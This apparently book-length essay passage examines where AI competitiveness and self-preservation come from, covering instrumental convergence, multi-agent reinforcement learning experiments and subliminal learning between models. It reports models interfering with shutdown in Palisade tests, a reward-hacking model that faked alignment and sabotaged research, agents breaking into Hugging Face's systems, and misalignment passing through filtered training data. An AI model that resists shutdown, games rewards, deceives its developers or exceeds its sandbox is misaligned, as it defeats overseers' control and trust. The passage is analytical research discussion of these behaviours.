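The main argument that competition and dominance would arise without human examples is based on goals, not instincts. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who reasoned from economics that any efficient system with a goal would also tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from being changed, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones. Even a chess program whose only goal was to win would have a reason to avoid being switched off during a game.

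The argument that AI systems would resist being switched off applies only to agents that can represent being switched off and act to prevent it. Ordinary chess engines have never resisted, because they only compare moves, and no move keeps the power on. The limitation to such agents used to make the argument seem remote, but it matters less now that companies give AI agents access to email and to the computers they run on.

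Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, put the argument to LeCun in an online discussion of the 2019 article, transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that disables that person. Its best policy is to press the button. In the passage Parlons Futur reproduces, Russell stresses that the agent has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

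Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the agent, and the person will switch it off with probability p. The agent's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty, c, for disabling anyone. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c, and the agent will press it only if

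1 − c > 1 − p, which means c < p.

If there is a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to protect the person.

LeCun replied similarly in the debate. He thought it would be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add more safeguards as problems appeared. He also pointed out that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He and Russell essentially agree about the calculation, but they disagree about whether designers can foresee the harmful means a capable agent might find in the real world, where it has many more possible actions than in the example.

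Pinker thinks this worry is self-refuting, because part of intelligence is choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He argues that an intelligent machine would not flood a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. But an agent can only balance the goals it has. Russell's robot understands its situation and still disables the person, because nothing in its reward gives any weight to the person's welfare.

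### How many goals favour staying on

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that both sides had missed the real question. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power would be the best policy, given one's beliefs about the goals an agent might have. Turner and several colleagues tried to answer this mathematically.

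A robot stands between two doors. The left door leads only to room A, where the robot must stay if it enters. The right door leads to a corridor where it can choose to stay in room B, C or D. Nobody knows what the robot likes, so we draw each room's value to it independently from the same continuous distribution, which means ties have probability zero.

The four rooms are interchangeable, so each has a 1/4 probability of being the one the robot values most. The robot should take the left door only if that room is A, so it should take the right door with probability 3/4. If the corridor had n rooms instead of three, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms.

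If room A stands for being switched off, three-quarters of these random goals are better served by staying on, even though none of them is to survive. Turner and his colleagues proved versions of this result for many larger environments.

The result depends heavily on how the values are drawn. If B, C and D always have the same value, there are only two values to compare, and the right door wins just half the time. If developers have trained the robot to value A most whenever someone asks it to stop, the right door never wins in that situation. The no-free-lunch theorems had a similar weakness, because the bank could learn little about real borrowers from an average over every possible rule. Trained goals aren't random, so we may learn equally little about real agents from an average over every possible goal. Turner's review also separates whether seeking power is optimal from whether an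 agent will learn to do it.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár replied to the objection about trained goals. They argued that training rules out goals that conflict with the rewards the agent received but leaves many others, so the agent's goal is still underdetermined. If shutdown never came up in training, the remaining goals may rank it in many different ways, and the counting argument can be applied to them. The reply still assumes that the agent's goal is something like a random pick from the remaining ones, but the agent's inductive bias will make some of them much more likely than others.

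In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked how an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these tendencies are at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

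An agent that tends to keep its options open may not try to seize resources. Resources usually bring more options, but trying to seize them is risky. An agent that attacks a power station could easily end up with fewer options than one that stays where it is, and an agent that prefers to leave less to chance would have a reason not to attack.

Heylighen objects to the paperclip story on the grounds that no computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes, and he extends this objection to instrumental goals in general. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world doesn't limit the number of moves or turns. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, as well as people.

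Computers play chess extremely well without examining every sequence of moves, which weakens the chess example. Similarly, a robot could notice a person reaching for its switch without listing every possible obstacle. Heylighen accepts that programs can use rules of thumb, but he thinks a language model's rules come from human text, which steers it towards steps that people would find sensible. If so, a system without human examples would lack that protection. He also accepts that, unless guardrails prevent it, an assistant trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, which would be a small but harmful instrumental goal. He thinks guardrails can prevent this.

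Even if Russell is right, the competition he predicts is rather impersonal. The coffee robot disables whoever is in its way, without seeking rank. It would seek lasting control over people only if its goal were never finished, or if its future tasks kept bringing it into conflict with them.

### Agents that never saw a person

Experiments with small learning agents can test some of this, because such agents begin with random behaviour and never see what people do.

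In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents on a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a delay the researchers could change. It could also fire a beam at its rival, and a rival hit twice disappeared from the game for a while. Firing the beam earned no points. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but they learned to shoot much more often when apples were scarce, since the remaining agent could then collect all the apples.

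In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted the same prey and did better if both were near it when one caught it. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because the harder skill was aiming a beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Greater ability made the agents better at whatever the game rewarded, which agrees with Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence has no special connection with domination.

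The design of Gathering made apples scarce and gave each agent a weapon but no way to trade. It included no reward for using the weapon.

Two years later, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of teams playing hide-and-seek among movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders gained a point for each moment they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb into them with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could use them. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

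People built competition into this game by making one team's gain the other's loss, but nobody told the hiders to keep ramps from their opponents. The hiders learned to control this resource because it helped them stay hidden, roughly as Omohundro would have predicted. Teammates shared a reward and cooperated, sometimes by passing each other boxes.

Neither game produced a lasting order of rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) looked for one directly in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Some earlier models of animal dominance had most of the behaviour written in. In DomWorld, for instance, each simulated animal followed a flowchart for when to attack and when to flee. Rachum and colleagues wanted to see how little of the behaviour they needed to write in.

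The agents played Chicken, in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 points each. The agents were divided into groups of six and played in random pairs. Each agent had its own neural network and could observe only which opponent it was facing. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained each agent to score as many points as possible.

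The scores alone explain why such agents stop being equal. Suppose that an opponent plays hawk with probability h. Playing hawk against it earns, on average,

5(1 − h) − 10h = 5 − 15h,

while playing dove earns −2h. Hawk is the better choice when 5 − 15h > −2h, which means when h is below 5/13, or about 38%. Against a timid opponent it therefore pays to be aggressive, and against an aggressive one it pays to give way. A small difference between two agents early in training will tend to grow, until one of them nearly always plays hawk and the other nearly always plays dove.

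The researchers trained 300 separate groups of six agents. Each group contains 15 pairs, and either member of a pair could become dominant, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns. The groups settled into 248 different ones. Each agent's position seems to have been a matter of chance, but the overall structure was not. Only 17 of the 248 patterns contained a loop, in which one agent dominates a second, the second a third, and the third the first. The other 231 ranked all six agents in a single order from top to bottom. If a coin toss had decided each pair, only about 2% of groups would have formed such a ranking, because just 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns are rankings of this kind.

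Rachum and colleagues compared the results with a study of 14 groups of four hens and found a similar mixture of firm ranks and arbitrary winners. Their agents also passed a hierarchy on to new populations. The hierarchies depended on the agents' ability to tell opponents apart, which the researchers tested by gradually taking that ability away.

These agents had no ancestors, no hormones and no text to learn from, so processes other than evolution can produce a pecking order. LeCun could fairly answer that the researchers practically built it in. They chose Chicken because its two stable outcomes are both unequal. Two people playing it repeatedly might agree to take turns as hawk and average 1.5 points each per round, but these agents couldn't see earlier rounds, so they couldn't keep track of turns. The agents probably didn't value rank either. Each had a stable tendency to be aggressive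 towards certain opponents because this had earned it points.

How often AI systems will come to dominate one another depends on how many of the tasks people give them are like Chicken, so the experiment doesn't show how common this will be. Some tasks probably are like Chicken, such as bargaining, where a deal between two stubborn parties can fall through and leave both worse off. A company could give agents such a task without having thought about dominance.

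### What people supply when there are no human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is the usual example of a machine that learned without human help. An earlier version of AlphaGo had learned from games by strong human players before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and nearly five million games, it beat that earlier version by 100 games to none. It discovered some openings that human experts already used, and later played others more often.

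Its makers still supplied a lot. They gave it the exact rules, which it used to look ahead during play. They scored a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so it learned nothing about playing gracefully or letting a beginner enjoy the game. They chose a network suited to patterns on a grid, and they used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change what a Go position means. People also invented Go, so its standard for ranking moves is as human in origin as a chess engine's, even though it copied none of its moves from people.

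The Go program trained only by trying to win games against itself. In a sense this made it extremely competitive, but only within the game, because it cannot represent anything else and its only possible actions are placing a stone or passing.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues developed for language models, seems to use the same idea. The model makes up its own programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The researchers used no problems written by people. The model got a larger reward for setting problems that were hard but possible. If it solved a problem in two attempts out of eight, for example, its reward for setting that problem would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but it would get nothing for setting one that it always or never solved. Some of the resulting models did better on coding and mathematics tests than models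 trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

But AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while Absolute Zero began with models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which were already pretrained on an enormous amount of human text. The "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. The researchers reported what they called an "uh-oh moment", when a Llama model, while inventing a problem, wrote that the aim was to outsmart other machines and "less intelligent humans".

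AlphaGo Zero could not have written such a sentence. The wording surely comes from human text, perhaps from programmers' boasting or stories about machines. But the researchers also rewarded the model for problems that were difficult to solve, so trying to outsmart a solver was close to the behavior they were rewarding. We can't determine from a single remark how much the text contributed and how much the reward did.

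### Reward-seeking in language models

The same uncertainty affects tests of whether language models resist being switched off. Chin describes experiments by Palisade Research in which models worked through mathematics problems after being warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In later tests with stronger instructions to allow shutdown, Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that an AI system would do nothing to keep itself running, although a test built around a shutdown is not an ordinary situation.

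Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning might partly explain why some models resisted being shut down. A model rewarded mainly for right final answers may learn to get around obstacles to reaching them, including instructions. On this explanation, a model could resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task, even if the model doesn't care about survival.

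In Palisade's tests, the models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. Shutdown would have kept them from finishing the mathematics either way, so a model that had only learned to finish its task shouldn't have behaved differently. A person would probably care much more about dying than about falling asleep, and a model that had learned from people might respond to the same distinction. A model with a longer-term goal might also do so.

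Developers have found more direct evidence that learning to seek reward can lead to other misconduct. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported training a model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model already had information about ways to cheat on programming tests, and it learned to cheat during the training. It then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research on detecting such cheating.

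An incident in July 2026 suggests the problem also occurs outside such experiments. During a test of their computer-security skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. One would expect this of systems trained to score well, though investigators can't observe motives directly.

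LeCun has said that such incidents don't worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told a reporter (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the leaky, badly designed "sandboxes" that were supposed to contain them. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. If they did so in pursuit of their assigned task, the incident resembles Russell's coffee robot more than it supports the view that machines without a survival instinct will stay within bounds.

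### Telling the explanations apart

An AI system might compete with people or try to control them because it inherited the tendency from human text, because training rewarded the behaviour, or because it worked out that competing would serve its goal. All three explanations can predict the same behaviour in a single test, but their predictions differ when researchers change either the text or the task and keep the other fixed.

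| Explanation | Different text, same task and reward | Same text, different task and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The system becomes more or less competitive, depending on how much rivalry it has read about and how writers portray it. | The system remains competitive in some settings where competing earns it nothing. |
| Reward | The system learns to compete whenever competing pays, whatever it has read. | The system becomes cooperative if training rewards cooperation for long enough, but old habits may persist at first. |
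| Instrumental reasoning | The system competes whenever it can see that this would help, provided it is equally capable and has the same goal. | The system stops competing as soon as it understands that this no longer helps, and may start in situations where nobody ever rewarded it. |

The apple-gathering agents fit the middle row, since they were not trained on text and their aggression depended on the supply of apples. The experiments that changed the text about AI a model was trained on fit the top row, though they concerned what AI systems do rather than how much people compete.

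Real systems may not fit any one row. In one version of the Anthropic experiment on cheating, researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated and collected the same rewards, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The reward taught the model to cheat in both versions. Whether it also turned to sabotage and deceit seems to have depended on what cheating meant, which the model could only have learned from what people write about cheats.

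A fuller test would need at least four models. Two would learn from ordinary text and two from text with most of the rivalry removed. Within each pair, one would train on tasks that reward competing and the other on tasks that reward cooperating. If inheritance matters most, the models that learned from the same text should resemble each other, and if reward matters most, the models that trained on the same tasks should. To detect instrumental reasoning, researchers would also need to put all four in a situation where competing would help but where none of them had ever been rewarded for it.

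## Whether a non-human teacher would make a difference

If a model learns rivalry from people, replacing them as its teachers might prevent this. Many models already learn partly from other models. Nobody has trained one on the writings of an intelligent animal or an alien, because we have none, but Darwin and others have imagined how such creatures would think. Their thought experiments help separate what is peculiar to people from what a model might learn from any teacher.

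### Models that learn from models

A developer can train one model on another's outputs or judgements. A student model trained on outputs learns to predict text that the teacher model generated, as Olmo 3 did with responses from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Engineers call this distillation, and companies use it to make cheap models that behave much like expensive ones.

To train on judgements, the developer has the student do the writing. The teacher may mark a whole answer, as the model did that scored Olmo 3's conversations from 0 to 1. It may also mark every token. In on-policy distillation, the student continues a piece of text, and at each position the training algorithm compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. Suppose the student thinks "fine" and "awful" equally likely after "The weather is", while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. One common measure of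 their disagreement, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

It is zero when the two models' predictions match exactly, so reducing it moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, even though the teacher has generated no text.

Both methods pass on human standards, even if the student never reads a sentence written by a person. A teacher that writes a tactful reply to a jealous manager learned how to do so from human emails. A teacher that marks such a reply as gracious or petty learned from human text what those words mean and which replies deserve them, and its developers shaped its standards further with their own examples and rewards. If the teacher also had a teacher, the standards reach the student through more steps. For example, the modern judge that taught talkie to write in listicles had itself learned that habit from an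 earlier source.

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a developer who deletes anything objectionable from what the teacher writes may still pass on the teacher's unwanted attitudes along with its skills.

### A liking for owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues released the best-known of these experiments in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. The researchers prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it produce only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student, when questioned, mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

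The control shows that training on just any list of numbers doesn't make a model talk about owls. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning, meaning that a trait passes through data whose meaning is unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student trained only to continue sequences such as "654, 823, 571" may mention owls when answering everyday questions.

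The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, and the student still produced harmful answers after the researchers removed any numbers with negative associations from the training data. The title of Hughes's news report on the research, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), indicates how harmful the answers were.

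Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as when both were GPT-4.1. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. A toy example with two weights shows the idea.

Suppose a model has weights a and b, both starting at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 3 and incidentally raises b by 1, so its answer about numbers changes from 0 to 4. The student starts with the teacher's original weights and is trained only to answer 4. Both weights affect that answer equally, so the first correction raises both by the same amount, say 0.4. The student's answer is now 0.8, which is closer to 4. Its preference for owls has also risen from 0 to 0.4, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

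The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small changes, the teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's in small steps of size η, its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

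Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never leads away from the teacher overall, whatever data it learns from. But a particular trait can still fail to transfer. If loving owls had lowered b by 1 in the toy example, the teacher would have answered 2, and the student would have raised b to match that answer instead of lowering it. If the student had started with different weights, a might have had nothing to do with owls, in which case raising it would not have made the student love them.

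The proof covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees nothing about later steps once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested multi-step training on a small network in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They found that the student's corrections kept leaning weakly towards the teacher throughout training, and that this lean helped cause the transfer.

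Their network came from another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, it has a few extra outputs that its training never uses, and these change only because the layers beneath them change. A student network learns to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training never includes a digit, a label or the teacher's classification of a digit, yet it picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

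In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect in language models to a direction in the model's internal activity, much like the persona vectors found for character traits. Telling a teacher that it loves cats shifts its activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on numbers the teacher writes develops a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it was writing numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. They also found that in one model, no such direction could produce a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire one from numbers either.

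The same shift has effects that make sense to a person, such as talk of cats, and effects that don't, such as a slight preference for some numbers over others. The effects that don't make sense depend on accidental details of a particular model's weights, which would explain why another model usually can't learn from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a finding that fits this: adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student makes the transfer stronger.

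### How much a different model can learn

Later work has made the shared starting model look less essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions that differ in only one or two respects. They counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table gives these counts and the typical size of the gain in those cases.

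| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and different corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
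| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the weakest of these effects is larger than chance would produce, but a gain of one or two points is much smaller than a gain of 35. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from training the student for so long that its language ability declined.

Part of the signal was just how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number the teacher had written with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher used it at the start of a sequence. The resulting lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in a version of GPT-4.1, so models apparently differ in how much the effect depends on the order of the numbers.

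Preferences passed between different models more easily when the student was trained on a teacher's judgements. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for bears and had them score the students' own writing token by token, after removing any text that mentioned bears or related words. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher put words related to bears among its ten likeliest next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, and the student learned to make similar predictions. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, the transfer fell sharply. Screening only the text would not have revealed the preference, because it was passed on through the scores.

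The sceptical paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular, low-compute method of fine-tuning. That claim is probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues also found the effect without using LoRA. Another of the paper's results matters more for values: a Qwen-based student's preference for wolves weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. The preference therefore looks more like part of a role than a standard the model applies everywhere.

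The student may not even acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked the target, such as owls, so their results can't distinguish a student that likes owls from one that just thinks of owls more readily. Telling them apart would require a teacher that hates owls. The experiment with the misaligned teacher is less open to this objection, because giving harmful advice is a behavior and not just a topic.

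These experiments mostly concern animals, trees and colours, and Cloud and colleagues say that more complex traits need further study. Nobody has shown that a preference for status or competition can pass through lists of numbers. But if it can, a developer could delete every competitive sentence a teacher writes and still pass on some of what the teacher learned from people. A chain of machine teachers might also add traits that didn't come from people. Blank and colleagues shifted some teachers' activity in random directions with no recognisable meaning, and the students picked up those shifts too. Over many generations, models that taught one another might drift away from their human sources in ways nobody chose. That would make them stranger, but there is no reason to expect it to leave them with no standards at all.

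An animal or alien teacher would not share its starting weights with a student, so it would presumably pass little to the student through this hidden channel. The student would have to learn from the meaning of the teacher's writings.

### Teachers reared like bees

In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), Darwin considered what morality would be like in another social species. He wrote that different animals have a sense of beauty but admire different things, and that they might likewise have a sense of right and wrong that led them to behave very differently. As an extreme case, he wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

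Suppose these people wrote trillions of words and somebody trained a model on them. The model would learn that killing one's brothers is sometimes admirable. It would probably also care much less about its own survival. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street imagines creatures that evolved to be like social insects. They devote themselves to the community and regard their own lives as good only so far as they are useful to it. A model trained on their writing might see nothing wrong with being replaced by a better one.

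Other lessons would stay the same with a non-human teacher. Darwin thought that any such animal would acquire "some feeling of right or wrong, or a conscience", so the student would still read about duty and blame. It would still have to learn where food is and which reports of it to trust. It could also still learn rivalry, because colonies of bees rob one another. The rivals would be colonies rather than individuals, so the student might be selfless towards its own side and merciless to everyone else.

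If the teachers lived alone, as orangutans mostly do, and seldom met except to mate, their writings would contain little about rank, loyalty or promises. Street uses the biological theory of reciprocal altruism to explain why people feel they should return favours and shun those who harm them on purpose. A species that rarely exchanged favours would have little use for either attitude. A model taught by such creatures might not try to outrank others, but it might not try to help them either. It could still learn to fight, since solitary animals defend territories and compete for mates, and it would learn a great deal about planning and patience.

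A practical difficulty with this example is that solitary animals have little reason to write for one another, so a species that left enough writing to train a model would probably not be very solitary.

A species without scarcity seems more likely to produce a peaceful AI. If everyone always had plenty to eat, there would be little to write about theft, hoarding or inheritance, just as the agents that gathered apples mostly ignored each other when apples were plentiful. But well-fed animals tend to have more offspring until something runs short, so such a species would need some other limit on its numbers. Status and time would also stay scarce however rich everyone was, since only one singer can be the best in the valley and nobody can attend two weddings at once. Without lessons about grain, the species' library could contain a larger share of lessons about prestige than ours does.

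A student of these teachers would also be badly prepared for a world with shortages. Its training data would include nothing about dividing a meal that isn't big enough, so its view on whether it ought to share the meal, draw lots or grab it would depend on its inductive bias.

The last teacher is never in danger. If values began with the need to stay alive, as Heylighen thinks, a being that nothing could harm would have had no such reason to rank anything above anything else. It might still have preferences if somebody had built it to enjoy music or finish proofs. But it would have no fear of death to write about and no admiration for courage, so its student would never read about a person who lied or killed to stay alive.

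Learning from a non-human teacher would remove one source of self-preservation in a model, but not the instrumental one that Russell described. The model would also miss lessons that protect people, because a teacher that cannot be injured has no reason to warn about things like knives. A model that had never learned how easily people get hurt could be more dangerous than one that had read many stories about blackmail.

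Human rules about sharing, fairness and safety exist largely because people are competitive and vulnerable, so a teacher without those traits would have needed them less. Someone who chose such a teacher to avoid human vices might therefore lose some human virtues too.

### What every problem-solver has to learn

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gives a reason to think that much would stay the same with a non-human teacher. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that we could talk with aliens because they would think in similar ways to us. He admits that his arguments are "very weak", but they are interesting because they don't assume that aliens share any of our biology.

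His argument from economics is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, it needs ways to represent things, causes and goals, and to remember what worked. No two scenes are identical in every detail, so a creature that took in each scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience.

Minsky's other argument, which he calls sparseness, is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every mind searching for ideas will find them first. As evidence, he describes an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most of them stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The only interesting thing any of them did was count.

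Arithmetic is also very hard to alter slightly. If an alien decided that 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would make 6 equal to 0, and then 4 + 5, which is 9, would have to equal 3. Such a system would be useless for keeping track of sheep. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or hopelessly complicated, so aliens will have the same arithmetic as us. A student taught by bees would learn that 2 + 2 = 4, and would probably learn much the same things about objects and causes as one taught by humans.

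This is a good argument about concepts, but it supports much weaker conclusions about values. An alien that has the concept of a goal may have any goal, just as two chess players share the concept of checkmate but each want to checkmate the other's king. Minsky's argument also assumes something about the aliens' values, since he says we could converse with them "provided they are motivated to cooperate". He concedes that his reasoning may apply only while a species is still concerned with survival and controlling the physical world. We might not be able to sympathise with what it came to care about later.

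Two items on his list of what intelligent aliens would need come close to values. One is economics, in the sense of using scarce resources efficiently, and the other is self-awareness, which he says provides for "the problem-solver's own welfare". A creature that avoids waste and looks after itself ranks some options above others. But these standards resemble the instrumental goals that Omohundro expected of any efficient system, and they imply nothing about what a creature should want or how it should treat anyone else.

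Perhaps some social values are as simple and isolated as counting. Returning help for help is a short rule, and Street notes that chimpanzees seem to follow something like it when they share food or groom each other. Species that evolved separately might all discover it, provided their members met often and could recognise one another. Worker bees would need it less, because they are sisters and benefit from helping the hive whether or not anyone returns the favour. So such a rule could be widespread without being universal and, unlike arithmetic, would depend on how a species lives.

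### Whether different teachers could find the same moral truths

Morality would be much more like arithmetic if moral facts existed independently of minds, as realists believe. Street defines realism about value as the claim that at least some facts about what is good, or what we have reason to do, hold whatever anyone feels or thinks about them, even after reflection. A realist will say that Hitler was morally depraved and that this would be true even if everybody came to admire him.

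If moral realism is right, bees, people and aliens might reach the same moral conclusions despite starting with very different attitudes, just as they would reach the same answers in arithmetic. A student could then learn moral truths from any sufficiently wise teacher. If values instead depend on attitudes that each species evolved, there is no shared set of conclusions for them to reach.

Street argues that realism fits badly with what we know about evolution. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

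1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the value judgements people make.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
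5. Realism therefore has no acceptable account of how evolution has affected our values.

Street's evidence for the influence of natural selection is that people in very different cultures agree on some basic reasons for doing things, such as that an action would save their lives, help their children or repay a kindness. Creatures who took kindness as a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. In her view, selection shaped simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, rather than whole moral principles, and these tendencies then influenced what we came to believe, along with culture and reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males would often feel that circumstances called for killing another male's young, and the mothers would not hold it against them for long. She adds that the evolutionary story is speculative and that her conclusions depend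 on its being roughly right.

The second step is only that there either is or isn't a relation, so most of the dispute is about the next two. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach it only by an extraordinary fluke. A realist could object that people also reflect on their values, which is like having a compass. She replies that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, reflection just compares one distorted judgement with another.

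If there is a relation between selection and moral truth, the natural suggestion is that selection favoured the ability to see moral truths. Street quotes Derek Parfit, who says that we were selected for our ability to respond to reasons as cheetahs were for their speed. She thinks it is a better explanation that people who believed they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more children. This explanation needs fewer assumptions, because it works whether or not the belief is true. It is also clearer, because we know why noticing a predator helps someone survive, but not why noticing an independent moral truth would. And it explains why people are ready to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many of us now reject that attitude, so someone who thinks that selection tracked the truth can hardly say that it spread because it was true.

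Some realists defend the idea, which Street rejects, that our moral attitudes track moral facts. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea are all flawed. Others identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what makes creatures flourish, which our ancestors could have detected much as they detected fires. Street answers that these realists would still have to explain how we came to be right about which natural facts are the moral ones.

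David Enoch gave one of the leading realist replies in 2010. He suggests that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them survive, so if survival is good, many of those judgements will be roughly true, even though their truth gave our ancestors no advantage. The match between our values and the moral facts is then not a coincidence, and Enoch can explain it without claiming that our ancestors perceived moral truths.

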